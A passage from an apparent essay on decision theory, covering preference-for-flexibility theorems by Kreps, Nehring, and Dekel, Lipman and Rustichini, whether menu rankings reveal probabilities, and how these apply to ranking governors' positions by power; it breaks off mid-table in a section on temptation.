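He then needed an axiom, which he called Indirect Stochastic Dominance, to ensure that the values of menus come from an expected best choice. He described it as a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". In effect, one act must be at least as good as another if, for every group of outcomes, it is at least as likely to yield a menu with something from that group. Compare a toss between {a, b} and {a, c} with a toss between {a} and the full menu {a, b, c}. Both always offer a, and both offer b half the time and c half the time. But the first toss always offers b or c, while the second does so only half the time, so the axiom requires the first toss to be at least as good.

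This excludes some people who satisfy the conditions of Kreps's theorem. If a person rates the power of menus with one, two and three outcomes at 1, 2 and 4, her ranking of menus alone has an additive representation. But if she also uses those ratings to judge acts, the toss between {a} and the full menu averages 2.5, while the toss between {a, b} and {a, c} averages 2. This violates the axiom, so no set of tastes fits her ranking of acts. A measure of power that rises by larger and larger amounts as options are added therefore can't be the expected value of the best choice if it is also used to rank gambles.

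### Nehring's unique answer

Numerical values for menus are still not enough to identify the tastes. Dekel and colleagues explain that Nehring gets a unique set by allowing only tastes with two levels, so an outcome either satisfies the person or doesn't.

The person who ranks menus by length is indifferent between menus of equal length, so the goals that only one outcome satisfies must all have the same weight, x, and the goals that exactly two outcomes satisfy must all have the same weight, y. Adding b to {a} satisfies two more goals, the one for b alone and the one for b or c, so it raises the menu's value by x + y. Then adding c satisfies only the goal for c alone, so it raises the value by x.

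Now suppose she is indifferent between a two-outcome menu and a gamble that gives her the full menu with probability q and a one-outcome menu otherwise. Then

q = (x + y) / (2x + y).

If q is 1/2, y is zero, and this is the representation with one goal per outcome. If q is 2/3, x and y are equal, and this is Kreps's construction. Each value of q from 1/2 up to but not including 1 gives exactly one ratio of y to x. With more outcomes the arithmetic is harder, but Möbius inversion, which Nehring also used to prove Kreps's theorem, recovers the weights from the values of the menus.

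How many sets of tastes fit the same ranking depends a good deal on whether we restrict tastes to two levels. Under one of the rotating tastes, a is worth 2, c is worth 1 and b is worth 0. We can split this taste into two goals worth 1 each, one that only a satisfies and one that either a or c satisfies. Together, they give every menu the same value as the original taste. Splitting all three rotating tastes this way gives six two-level goals, which are the seven from Kreps's construction without the one that no menu can satisfy. We get the same six if we start from tastes that rotate the other way, so that people who want the railway would settle for the hospital instead of the dam.

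Three sets of tastes therefore assign the same value to every menu, and no gamble between menus can distinguish them. Nehring's condition rules out two of them, leaving the set with six goals. That set is twice as large as necessary here, and Dekel and colleagues note that his sets of tastes are typically not minimal. If governors do have second choices, his method will give unique weights without revealing what those second choices are.

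The restriction is easier to defend if the two-level items are not meant to be tastes. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1996), an earlier working-paper version of the study, applies the same theorem to freedom of choice and treats the value of a menu as a sum over several attributes. A menu either has or lacks an attribute such as "offers some way to travel", so two levels are enough. But on this reading the unique weights measure how much each attribute contributes to freedom, and a person could accept them without thinking any goal more probable than another.

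## What do Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini gain by putting lotteries on the menu?

In Dekel and colleagues' model, a menu is any non-empty set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. A provincial governor's menu might contain a guaranteed railway and an even chance of a hospital or a dam, which she could get by leaving the decision to an evenly split commission. If she picks the second option, chance decides between the hospital and the dam after she has chosen. In Nehring's gambles, chance determined which menu a person got, but the items on each menu were certain.

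Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini admit that menus of lotteries are artificial when the outcomes are dishes. But they suggest that a diner cares less about the dish than about its spices, temperature and texture, and that each dish is a lottery over those qualities. Lotteries are a more natural way to model power, because few office holders can guarantee a result.

### What a lottery can reveal

Under an *expected-utility taste*, a lottery is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a railway is worth 2 and a dam 1, an even chance of either is worth 1.5.

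The person's ranking of governors by how many of three projects they could choose from is consistent with both specialist tastes, which have no second choice, and rotating tastes, which have one. Adding lotteries to the menu makes it possible to distinguish the two sets of tastes.

Suppose a governor can choose between a guaranteed railway and a coin flip between a hospital and a dam. Dekel and colleagues ask what she gains if we add to her menu a coin flip between a railway and a hospital.

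| Taste | Railway | Hospital or dam | Added: railway or hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, wants railway | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Specialist, wants hospital | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist, wants dam | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Rotating, wants railway | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rotating, wants hospital | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rotating, wants dam | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Under the specialist tastes, the new lottery is never better than the best item already on the menu, so the menu is worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5 with or without it. Under the rotating tastes, a governor whose first choice is the hospital and second choice is the railway gains 0.5, which raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. So a person who thinks the longer menu gives more power can't have the specialist tastes, and a person who sees no difference can't have the rotating ones.

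The same menus also distinguish the three sets of tastes that Nehring's gambles could not: the rotating tastes, the tastes that rotate in the opposite direction, and the six two-level goals.

| Menu | Rotating | Rotating the other way | Six two-level goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway; hospital | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Railway; even chance of hospital or dam | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| The same, plus even chance of railway or hospital | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

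Lotteries show how much a governor likes her second choice compared with her first and her last, which menus of projects without lotteries can't show in this example. But the person then has to rank infinitely many menus.

### Mixing menus

To state the axioms, we need a way to mix menus. The *mixture* of two menus is the set of all lotteries we can make by combining one lottery from each menu in a fixed proportion. For example, an even mixture of {railway, hospital} and {dam} contains two lotteries. One gives an even chance of a railway or a dam, and the other gives an even chance of a hospital or a dam.

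Dekel and colleagues assume throughout that the ranking is complete and transitive and that at least one menu is strictly better than another. They also assume *continuity*, which means that a small enough change to either of two menus doesn't reverse a strict preference between them. Two menus are close if every lottery on each is close to some lottery on the other. The remaining axioms are about mixing:

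- *Indifference to randomization*: a menu is exactly as good as the larger menu that also contains every mixture of its own items.
- *Independence*: if A is strictly better than B, then a mixture of A with any menu C is strictly better than a mixture of B with C in the same proportion.
- *Weak independence*: the same holds, but only when A contains B.

Indifference to randomization is the mildest of the three. Someone with expected-utility preferences never gains from tossing a coin to choose between two items, because the toss is worth the average of the two and she could have picked the better one.

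Independence implies indifference to randomization. Let A be {railway, hospital}, and let A⁺ be the menu of all lotteries between the two. An even mixture of A with A⁺ is A⁺, because mixing in the railway produces every lottery with at least an even chance of a railway, and mixing in the hospital produces the rest. An even mixture of A⁺ with itself is also A⁺. If the agent strictly preferred A to A⁺, or A⁺ to A, independence would require a strict preference between these two mixtures. Since the mixtures are the same menu, the agent must be indifferent between A and A⁺.

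### Three representations

Dekel and colleagues describe three ways to represent a ranking of these menus, all of which use expected-utility tastes but differ in the aggregator. Every taste must be *relevant*. With finitely many tastes, this means that for each taste there are two menus whose best values differ only under that taste, and one is preferred to the other. Without this condition, we could keep adding tastes that don't affect the ranking.

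| Representation | Aggregator | Axioms, besides those assumed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any, as long as the resulting value is continuous and every taste is relevant | Indifference to randomization |
| Ordinal | Strictly increasing | Weak independence and monotonicity, according to the 2001 paper |
| Additive | Weighted sum, possibly with negative weights | Independence |

Theorem 1 shows that a ranking has a weak representation if and only if it satisfies the axioms in the table. If one weak representation of a ranking has finitely many tastes, every other one has the same tastes. The aggregator is also unique, apart from relabelling the tastes or changing the scale on which we measure each one. With infinitely many tastes, two sets can differ only in tastes that lie arbitrarily close to others in both sets. Theorem 1 doesn't assume monotonicity, and it allows the rule that judges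 a menu by the lowest of the best values it gives each taste.

Theorem 4 covers the additive representation. If the ranking also satisfies monotonicity, all the weights are positive. If a ranking has an additive representation, every weak representation of it is also additive once we rescale the overall value. With lotteries on the menu, we can therefore no longer replace the sum with a rule under which goals interact, as we always could in Kreps's setting.

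Theorem 3 has one part about when an ordinal representation exists and another about its size. The existence claim is wrong as the 2001 paper states it, because weak independence is too weak. To see this, suppose there are only two outcomes, a railway and a hospital. For any menu, let m be the highest chance of a railway on offer and n the highest chance of a hospital, and let the menu's value be

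m + (1 − m) × n / 2.

A hospital matters here only to the extent that the governor can't guarantee a railway, so the menus {railway} and {railway, hospital} are both worth 1. A higher m always makes the menu better, and a higher n does so whenever m is below 1. Suppose menu A contains menu B and is strictly better. Then m must be below 1 for B, and it stays below 1 when we mix B with any other menu, so mixing A with that other menu is still strictly better than mixing B with it. The ranking therefore satisfies weak independence, along with monotonicity and continuity.

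But the ranking has no ordinal representation. With two outcomes there are only two expected-utility tastes apart from total indifference, one for the railway and one for the hospital. Any representation must include the taste for the hospital, since n sometimes matters. Adding a hospital to {railway} improves the best value under that taste, so a strictly increasing aggregator would rank {railway, hospital} above {railway}. But the two menus tie in the ranking.

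The 2001 proof assumes that if two menus tie and one contains the other, they still tie after we mix both with a third menu, but weak independence doesn't cover ties. If we also require mixing to preserve ties, the proof works for finitely many tastes. The argument about power doesn't need this theorem, because independence and monotonicity together give a sum with positive weights, which is strictly increasing.

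### Straight lines and the uniqueness proof

The uniqueness proof in Theorem 1 is mostly geometry. We can draw all the lotteries over a railway, a hospital and a dam as a triangle. Each corner gives one outcome for sure, and a lottery lies nearer to a corner the more probable that outcome is. Lotteries that are equally good under an expected-utility taste lie on a straight line, and all such lines for that taste are parallel.

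Suppose a governor can arrange any lottery in which no project has more than an even chance. Her menu is a smaller triangle inside the big one, and each of its sides lies along an indifference line of one specialist taste. We want to know whether someone who ranks positions by power also counts a rotating taste, under which a hospital is worth 2, a railway 1 and a dam 0. The best lottery on her menu under this taste gives an even chance of a hospital or a railway. It is worth 1.5 and is at a corner of the small triangle.

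We can now cut off that corner along the line where the rotating taste's value is 1.25. The governor can still get an even chance of any project, so no specialist taste is worse off. Only the best value under the rotating taste falls, from 1.5 to 1.25. If these four tastes are the only candidates, anyone who thinks the governor has lost power must be counting the rotating taste.

In the general proof, we make the same cut for every taste at once. Suppose two sets of expected-utility tastes represent the same ranking, and one set contains a taste t that the other lacks. For every taste in either set, we draw one of its indifference lines and discard the lotteries on the better side. Because the lines are straight, we can place them so that each forms its own stretch of the remaining menu's boundary. We then undo the cut for t. This enlarges the menu but raises the best available value only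 under t.

In the representation without t, each taste's best value is the same for both menus, so the menus must be ranked equally. The aggregator in the representation with t must therefore assign them the same value, even though one is better under t. Dekel and colleagues show that essentially every comparison that depends on t alone can be written this way. The aggregator therefore never depends on t, which contradicts the requirement that every taste be relevant.

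The tastes are unique, so we can compare people by them, which we couldn't do in Kreps's setting. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank positions by power, each using finitely many goals, and extra options make a difference for Ben whenever they make a difference for Ann. Then, by Theorem 2, Ben's set of goals includes all of Ann's.

### From independence to a sum

To see how independence produces a sum, we can describe each menu by a list of the highest utility it offers each taste. When we mix two menus evenly, each entry in the mixture's list is the average of the two menus' entries for that taste, because an expected-utility chooser gets the best lottery in the mixture by combining the best lottery from each menu.

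Independence does the same for overall values. By a standard theorem of Herstein and Milnor, a ranking that satisfies independence and the other axioms has a numerical value V for which a mixture is worth the average of its parts. For closed menus that already include all their own mixtures,

V(λA + (1 − λ)B) = λV(A) + (1 − λ)V(B),

where λ is the share of A. So V depends only on the lists, and averaging two lists averages their values. With finitely many tastes, a rule like this has to be a weighted sum of the entries, plus a constant. With infinitely many, a theorem of Riesz gives an integral in place of the sum. The proof starts with every possible expected-utility taste on a common scale and drops those that the weights leave out.

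Independence excludes the rule that multiplies two best values and adds a third. Under the specialist tastes, this rule values the menus {a} and {b} at 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 each. Independence would require an even chance of a or b to be worth 3 as well, but the rule values it at 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25. The sum that gave the same ranking of plain menus values all three at 7. A person who uses the multiplying rule therefore reveals it when she ranks a coin toss between the two projects above either project alone.

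Restricting tastes without adding lotteries would not have been enough. Dekel and colleagues report that, in Kreps's setting, no restriction on tastes both leaves every ranking he considered with an additive representation and excludes all inherently non-additive rules.

Kreps's consistency axiom, which the earlier proofs needed as a separate assumption, now follows from independence and monotonicity. Suppose that adding B to A is worth nothing, but adding B to A ∪ C is worth something. Compare two even mixtures:

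- P mixes A with A ∪ B ∪ C.
- Q mixes A ∪ B with A ∪ C.

Every lottery in P is also in Q, so Q is at least as good as P by monotonicity. Since A ties with A ∪ B, independence makes Q tie with an even mixture of A and A ∪ C. By assumption, A ∪ B ∪ C is strictly better than A ∪ C, so P is strictly better than that mixture and therefore better than Q. This contradicts the first step, so adding B to A ∪ C must also be worth nothing. Dekel and colleagues credit Nehring with a critical step in this argument.

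### The 2007 correction

In 2007 the three economists published a corrigendum with Todd Sarver. *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) gives the corrected additive theorem with a full proof. The corrected theorem replaces the original continuity axiom with two others.

One axiom is the usual continuity axiom for lotteries, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse. The new axiom, *L continuity*, requires a good menu G, a bad menu H and a number N with the following property. If two menus are within a small distance ε of each other, and we replace a share Nε of one with G and the same share of the other with H, then the one with G is at least as good. In effect, this limits how fast a menu's value can change as the menu changes.

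The original proof needed such a limit. It extended V from menus to differences between menus and treated the extended function as continuous, but the axiom provided continuity only on menus. With L continuity, the corrected proof can bound the extended function directly.

This correction adds no restriction in the case of power, because any monotone ranking already satisfies L continuity. To show this, let G contain every lottery, let H contain only the lottery that makes all outcomes equally probable, and let N be the number of outcomes. The mixture with G then contains the mixture with H, so by monotonicity it is at least as good. A ranking therefore has an additive representation with positive weights if and only if it is complete and transitive and satisfies the usual continuity axiom, independence and monotonicity.

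### Is independence a fair demand on power?

The result now depends mainly on independence, so the argument that coherent rankings of power contain a goal distribution depends on whether coherence requires independence. Dekel and colleagues defend independence in two steps, and they say the defence is about how a rational person should choose.

Suppose a fair coin decides which province an official will govern. In one province she could build a railway or a hospital, and in the other only a dam. The first step of the defence treats this as a lottery over menus and applies the ordinary independence argument to it. If we improve what she can do in the first province, the lottery should improve, because the other province is unchanged and she will govern only one of them. Nehring's use of Savage's axioms commits him to roughly this step.

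The second step replaces the lottery over menus with a mixture of menus. The official now has to choose before the toss between "railway if heads, dam if tails" and "hospital if heads, dam if tails". In both versions, if she has an expected-utility taste, she will build a railway after heads if she prefers railways to hospitals, and a hospital if she prefers hospitals. Since the results are the same whatever she turns out to want, she should be indifferent between the lottery over menus and the mixture. She need not know what would make her prefer one project to the other, but she must be sure that her later taste will satisfy independence, and she must not mind whether the coin lands before or after she chooses.

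When the subject is power, the person who ranks the positions is usually not the person who will hold them. The second step still works if every goal that counts is an expected-utility goal, but otherwise it can fail. For example, an official who wants to be fair to two towns might prefer tossing a coin for a hospital to giving it to either town outright, so the option to randomize would make her position more useful to her. We could count "the town got the hospital by a fair draw" as a separate outcome, but then the person who ranks positions must already know which features of a decision matter to the people who might make it.

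The first step is harder to carry over to power. Someone who thinks power is partly about reliability might measure it by squaring the highest chance of success that the holder can secure for each project, then adding up the squares.

| Menu | Highest chance of railway, hospital, dam | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Hospital | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of railway or hospital | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
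| Railway; hospital | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

Her ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, and it satisfies indifference to randomization. It also has an ordinal representation, so by Theorem 1 her goals are unique, and they are the three specialist ones. But her ranking breaks independence. The railway menu and the hospital menu tie, so an even mixture of them should tie with both, but she ranks it below them. No weighted sum over goals can therefore reproduce her ranking, whatever the weights.

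A defender of independence could reply that she is making a mistake, because if the holder is equally likely to want a railway or a hospital, a certain railway and an even chance of either project satisfy the holder equally often. That is correct, but she never claimed to be measuring how often holders get what they want. She thinks that someone who can guarantee one result has more power than someone who can only give two results an even chance, and in ordinary speech, having the power to do something usually means being able to do it reliably. To call her incoherent, we would need to assume that power is expected success at achieving goals, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

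Independence has more force if she uses her ranking to choose positions for people whose goals she doesn't know. She would then have a reason to care how often those people succeed, and her squares would sometimes lead her to pick a position in which they succeed less often. This gives her a reason to adopt the axiom for that purpose, but it doesn't show that her original ranking of power was confused.

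### Other kinds of taste

The tastes are unique only among expected-utility tastes. If we allow others, several sets of tastes can again fit the same ranking. For example, we can split the goal of building a railway into two goals. The value of the first rises with the chance of a railway only until that chance reaches one half, and the value of the second rises only beyond one half. Neither is an expected-utility taste, but together they give a menu the same value as the original goal did, which is the highest chance of a railway on the menu. So a ranking of menus that comes from three specialist goals could also come from four, two of them about the railway.

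The alternative set is larger in this example, and by the second part of Theorem 3 it always is. If a ranking has an ordinal representation with finitely many expected-utility tastes, then any other set of tastes that represents the ranking with a strictly increasing aggregator must contain more tastes.

The proof picks a lottery inside the triangle and one of the expected-utility tastes. A straight line through the lottery separates everything this taste ranks above it from the rest. The proof takes the rest as a menu. Adding any lottery from beyond the line improves this menu, since it raises the best value under that taste. An alternative set of tastes has to reproduce this, so the menu must be what remains after we discard, for each of several alternative tastes, everything above some level. Indifference to randomization ensures that each of these cuts leaves a region with no dents or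 holes. After finitely many such cuts, what remains can have a single straight edge across the triangle only if one of the cuts made that edge by itself. So for each expected-utility taste, some alternative taste must have the same line through the chosen lottery. One alternative taste can't have two different lines through the same lottery, so there must be at least as many alternative tastes as original ones. A further step shows that the numbers can be equal only if the two sets are the same.

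By the minimality result, expected-utility tastes offer the shortest explanation of the ranking, which is a reason to prefer them. But the shortest explanation may not describe what the person has in mind. Someone who thinks governors care about the chance of a railway only up to one half, or only beyond it, has four goals in mind, even though three would explain her ranking.

The result also requires a strictly increasing aggregator. Without one, the expected-utility description can be longer than one that allows other kinds of taste. Dekel and colleagues point out that a single taste of another kind can produce a ranking whose weak representation needs several expected-utility tastes. For example, someone might believe that all governors want the same thing, to know in advance what will be built. Such governors value a lottery by the probability of its most probable project, whichever project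 that is. The value of a menu is then the highest probability that the governor can secure for any one project.

This ranking satisfies the axioms for a weak representation, so Theorem 1 gives it a unique set of expected-utility tastes, which are the three specialist ones. The aggregator takes the largest of the three tastes' best values. On this description, governors may want a railway, a hospital or a dam, although the person who made the ranking thought they had one goal, which was none of these.

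## Can the weights on tastes be read as probabilities?

When menus contain lotteries, independence and monotonicity give each taste behind a person's ranking of menus a positive weight. Dekel and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that these weights are probabilities, although they call that a natural hope. If the weights were probabilities, we could infer a distribution over the person's goals from her ranking.

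Suppose a governor can build a railway, a hospital or nothing, and a woman who ranks governors' positions counts two goals. Some governors want a railway and care about nothing else, and the others feel the same way about a hospital. The stakes of each goal are the gain from getting its project. She orders menus by

V(A) = 0.5 × (highest chance of a railway in A) + 1.5 × (highest chance of a hospital in A).

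She is therefore indifferent between a position that guarantees a railway and one that offers a one-in-three chance of a hospital, since both are worth 0.5. So the hospital goal counts three times as much as the railway goal in her ranking, but there could be many reasons for this.

| Probability of railway goal | Its stakes | Probability of hospital goal | Its stakes | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
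| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

Only the products enter the formula, so people with these three sets of beliefs would rank every menu the same way, including every menu of lotteries. Any probability p strictly between 0 and 1 for the railway goal gives the same products if the stakes are 0.5/p for the railway and 1.5/(1 − p) for the hospital. For example, she could think that only one governor in a hundred wants a hospital, provided the stakes are 150 when one does.

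In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, Ahn and Sarver prove that two additive representations with finitely many expected-utility tastes fit the same ranking if and only if they have the same tastes and their products are in the same proportions. This is consistent with the uniqueness result for the aggregator, which let us change the scale on which we measure each taste.

The third step of the argument about power required at least one goal distribution to fit the ranking. With finitely many goals, *every* distribution that gives each listed goal a positive probability fits it, as long as we can adjust the stakes to match. So we can infer from the ranking which goals the person counts, but not how probable she thinks each one is.

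### Why bets seem to reveal probabilities

Savage could infer probabilities because he assumed that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Suppose a woman would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if it stays dry. If the money is worth as much to her in either case, she must think rain is more likely. Economists call a utility *state-independent* when every consequence has the same value in every state of the world, and *state-dependent* otherwise. Anscombe and Aumann made the same assumption in their 1963 version of the theory, in which the consequences are lotteries. When utility is state-independent, the weights on the states can differ only because the probabilities do, so dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

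In a menu model, the "states" are the tastes. Dekel and colleagues point out that the standard method needs preferences that don't vary from state to state, but a person values flexibility only because her later preferences do vary. If every outcome had the same value under every taste, there would be only one taste.

The assumption is open to question even for ordinary bets. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a case that Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we try to learn his opinion of her chances from his bets. In one of Baccelli's versions, he thinks the two results equally likely, but he would enjoy money only half as much if she died. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Yet the weights are 0.5 × 1 on her survival and 0.5 × 0.5 on her death, so Savage's method would assign her survival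 a probability of 2/3. Baccelli argues that the axioms always allow us to rescale Mr Smith's utility until it is the same in both states, but don't justify doing so. Tsakas (2025) likewise states that choices between bets identify beliefs only if we assume that utility is state-independent.

In another version, nothing would matter to Mr Smith if his wife died, so he would be indifferent to any winnings he might collect in that event. Using Savage's method, we would then conclude that he thinks her death impossible. The same problem can arise with power. Suppose half of all governors don't care what gets built. Every menu is equally good for them, so they don't affect a ranking of menus by expected best choice. We therefore can't tell from the ranking how much of the total probability belongs to the goals on the list.

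### A good that everyone values equally

We need more than a ranking of menus, or at least an assumption about what is on them, to separate probabilities from stakes. In the solution Dekel and colleagues sketch, the diner doesn't know what she will want to eat, but she knows how much she will care about the bill. Each menu item combines a dish with a price, and its value is the value of the dish, which depends on her taste, plus the value of the money, which doesn't.

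Attaching a cash bonus to one of the governor's projects shows why this works. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.5 to him whatever he wants to build, which is too little to make him switch projects. If the bonus comes with the railway, he collects it only if he wants a railway, so it adds 0.5 times the probability that he wants one to the menu's value.

| Probabilities of railway and hospital goals | Both projects, no bonus | Bonus with the railway | Bonus with the hospital |
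|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 2 | 2.125 | 2.375 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 2 | 2.375 | 2.125 |

The three people who agreed about every menu of projects now disagree about where to put the bonus. Dekel and colleagues left a full treatment for later work, but conjectured that probabilities are unique if utility is the sum of two parts, one of which is state-independent. Schenone (2016) proved this conjecture in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*.

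The result depends on the assumption about money, which can't be confirmed from the ranking. Someone who is indifferent about where to put the bonus might think the two goals are equally probable. Or she might think that the hospital goal is three times as probable and that governors who want a railway care three times as much about money as those who want a hospital.

Although many positions come with money, a ranking of positions by power still doesn't supply the data we need, because money gives an office holder power mainly through what he can do with it. If he can spend it on the hospital he wants, its value depends on his goal and isn't a separate term in the sum. If he can spend it only on himself, it may be worth a great deal to one governor and nothing to an ascetic. The person who ranks positions can use money as a common measure only if he has already decided how much it matters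 under each goal.

### Powers that depend on public events

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses menus that depend on something everyone can observe. In his example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier before she knows what demand will be. The contract can depend on a public index of consumer confidence, but not on demand, which only she will observe. If high confidence makes high demand more probable, her ranking of such contracts can reveal her probabilities.

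The method carries over to governors whose powers depend on an election. Suppose the Red and Blue parties are equally likely to win, and the winner will appoint the governor. The woman who ranks the positions makes two judgements:

- Raising the best available chance of a hospital by 10 percentage points if the Reds win is as good as raising it by 20 points if the Blues win.
- Raising the best available chance of a railway by 30 points if the Reds win is as good as raising it by 10 points if the Blues win.

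If the stakes of a hospital are the same whoever wins, they cancel from the first comparison. She must therefore think a Red governor twice as likely as a Blue one to want a hospital. By the same reasoning, she thinks a Red governor one third as likely to want a railway. Let h be the probability that a Blue governor wants a hospital. The probabilities for a Red governor must add up to 1, so

2h + (1 − h)/3 = 1,

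which gives h = 0.4. She thinks that 40 per cent of Blue governors want a hospital and 80 per cent of Red ones do. Once we know these probabilities, we can also work out the stakes.

If she thought each goal equally common in both parties, each ratio would be 1 and any value of h would solve the equation. Each public event has its own probability distribution over tastes, and Sadowski shows that, in general, there must be as many linearly independent distributions as there are tastes. Twenty goals therefore require at least twenty public events that shift the goals' probabilities in different ways.

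People do rank positions of this kind, since many constitutions give a president extra powers in an emergency. But an emergency can change how much a goal matters as well as how many people have it. During an epidemic, more governors would want a hospital, and the hospital would also do more good. Sadowski assumes that events change only the probabilities and leave the stakes fixed. He proves that any ranking that can be represented with changing stakes can also be represented with fixed ones. We therefore can't use the ranking to check whether we were right to hold the stakes fixed.

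He also takes the probabilities of the public events as known. To derive them from the ranking as well, he has to assume state-independence again, because he needs prizes, such as a dollar or nothing, whose value doesn't depend on the event.

### What people later choose

Ahn and Sarver instead add a record of what the person picks from her menus. If governors who can build either project choose the hospital three times out of four, the hospital goal has probability 0.75 and the other goal has probability 0.25. Dividing the products 1.5 and 0.5 by these probabilities gives stakes of 2 for each goal. If governors had chosen the hospital one time out of four, the stakes would have been 6 for the hospital goal and 2/3 for the other.

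Two conditions link the person's ranking of menus to the record of her choices from them. If adding an option improves a menu, she must sometimes choose that option. If she sometimes chooses it, other than to break a tie, adding it must improve the menu. Ahn and Sarver call state-independence artificial and argue that observed choices are a more compelling benchmark.

In their model, though, the probabilities come entirely from the record. The two conditions ensure only that the ranking and the record involve the same tastes. Any positive frequencies are then compatible with any positive weights, because we can always adjust the stakes to compensate. A woman who ranks positions by power could learn that governors choose hospitals 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent of the time, and neither figure would conflict with her ranking. The record is evidence about governors, and it is evidence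 about her beliefs only if we assume that she predicted their choices correctly.

A record of this kind may also reflect the wrong goals. General power is supposed to cover a wide range of purposes, including some that no governor has had. If only ambitious engineers have ever run for governor, their choices show only what such people could use the office for.

### Preferences about having a goal

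Edi Karni and several co-authors developed another approach, which requires a second ranking. *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty* (Karni and Safra, 2016) applies it to menus. The decision maker can compare outcomes across moods as well as within them. For example, he may prefer hearing Beethoven's Ninth in a good mood to hearing Mozart's *Requiem* when depressed. He ranks lotteries over pairs of a mood and an outcome.

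For governors, we could ask the woman to compare two hypothetical lotteries. In both, the governor is equally likely to want a railway or a hospital. In the first, he gets what he wants only if it is a railway, and in the second, only if it is a hospital. Since the lotteries specify the probabilities, her answer depends only on the stakes and not on her own beliefs about governors. If she is indifferent, the stakes are equal, and her weights of 0.5 and 1.5 must come from probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

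Karni and Safra require the two rankings to agree about comparisons that involve only one mood. If the rankings do agree, and every mood sometimes affects the ranking of menus, the probabilities are unique. But Karni and Safra admit that people generally can't choose their moods, and so can express these preferences only in words. Baccelli regards this as a real drawback, because economists usually infer preferences from choices. He argues, however, that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility has to go beyond choices.

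Someone who ranks positions for other people may find the question less strange, because she might actually have to decide whether to help a person who wants a railway or one who wants a hospital. But we would learn from her answer how much she thinks each goal matters, and she can rank positions by power without answering the question.

Economists have found other ways to identify probabilities. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, obtain unique beliefs in a model with many periods by using the person's willingness to trade present benefits for future ones. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that probabilities and state-dependent utilities can often be separated for people who depart from expected utility. The argument about power can't easily use Mononen's result, because the argument relies on independence to obtain a sum over goals.

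### Scaling every goal from 0 to 1

Giving every goal the same scale, with 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best, amounts to picking the second row of the first table and ignoring the others. The stakes are then equal by definition, and the weights 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.25 and 0.75 once we divide them by their total. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but we got them by choosing that row.

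The result also depends on how we make the scales equal. Suppose a ranking gives the same weight to two goals, each scaled from 0 to 1. Under the first goal, a railway is worth 1, and a hospital and a dam are each worth 0. Under the second, a hospital is worth 1, a dam 0.5 and a railway 0.

| How we scale each goal | Weight on first goal | Weight on second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
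| Values average 0, their squares add up to 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Worst outcome 0, values add up to 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

All three rows describe the same ranking. Ahn and Sarver use the second row's scale in one of their proofs because it is convenient for comparing representations. They don't treat the resulting weights as the person's beliefs.

Even if everyone agreed to scale goals from 0 to 1, the weights would depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the governor, who can build a railway, a hospital or nothing, could also close the province's only clinic. For governors who want a hospital, closing the clinic is as far below building nothing as building a hospital is above it. Governors who want a railway are indifferent between closing the clinic and building nothing. The range of the hospital goal has doubled, so after rescaling, its weight doubles from 1.5 to 3. Its share of the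 total rises from 3/4 to 6/7, although the woman ranks all the original menus as before. If these shares were probabilities, adding the clinic's closure to the list would have made governors more likely to want a hospital.

The case for equal scales is stronger if we treat them as part of the definition of power. One might define power as the ability to get what one wants, however much or little it matters. A person who adopts this definition has a reason to count success at every goal equally, and if she weights goals only by how common she thinks they are, her weights are probabilities. But we would need to know that she ranks positions this way, and we can't learn that from her ranking. If she holds the beliefs in the first row of the first table, assuming equal scales would lead us to conclude that she expects three governors in four to want a hospital, when she expects only half of them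 to.

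## What happens when a ranking breaks one of the axioms?

Economists have found sensible rules behind many rankings that break one of the axioms, and some of these rules do not use a single probability distribution over goals. According to the argument about power, any ranking that breaks an axiom is incoherent. But if someone could reasonably use one of these rules to rank positions by power, breaking an axiom is not enough reason to exclude her ranking.

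### Options that do harm

A dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves burgers, which violates monotonicity. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe such a person with two utility functions. The first, u, measures how good an item is when nothing else is on the menu, and the second, v, measures how tempting it is. A menu is worth

V(A) = the highest u(a) + v(a) of any item a in A, minus the highest v(b) of any item b in A.

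The dieter picks the item with the highest u + v. If she picks a while b is the most tempting item, the menu is worth u(a) − [v(b) − v(a)]. The difference v(b) − v(a) is the utility she loses by exercising self-control.

Suppose salad has a u of 3 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 1.

| Menu | Mild temptation (burger's v is 1) | Strong temptation (burger's v is 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 3 | 3 |
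| Burger | 1 | 1 |
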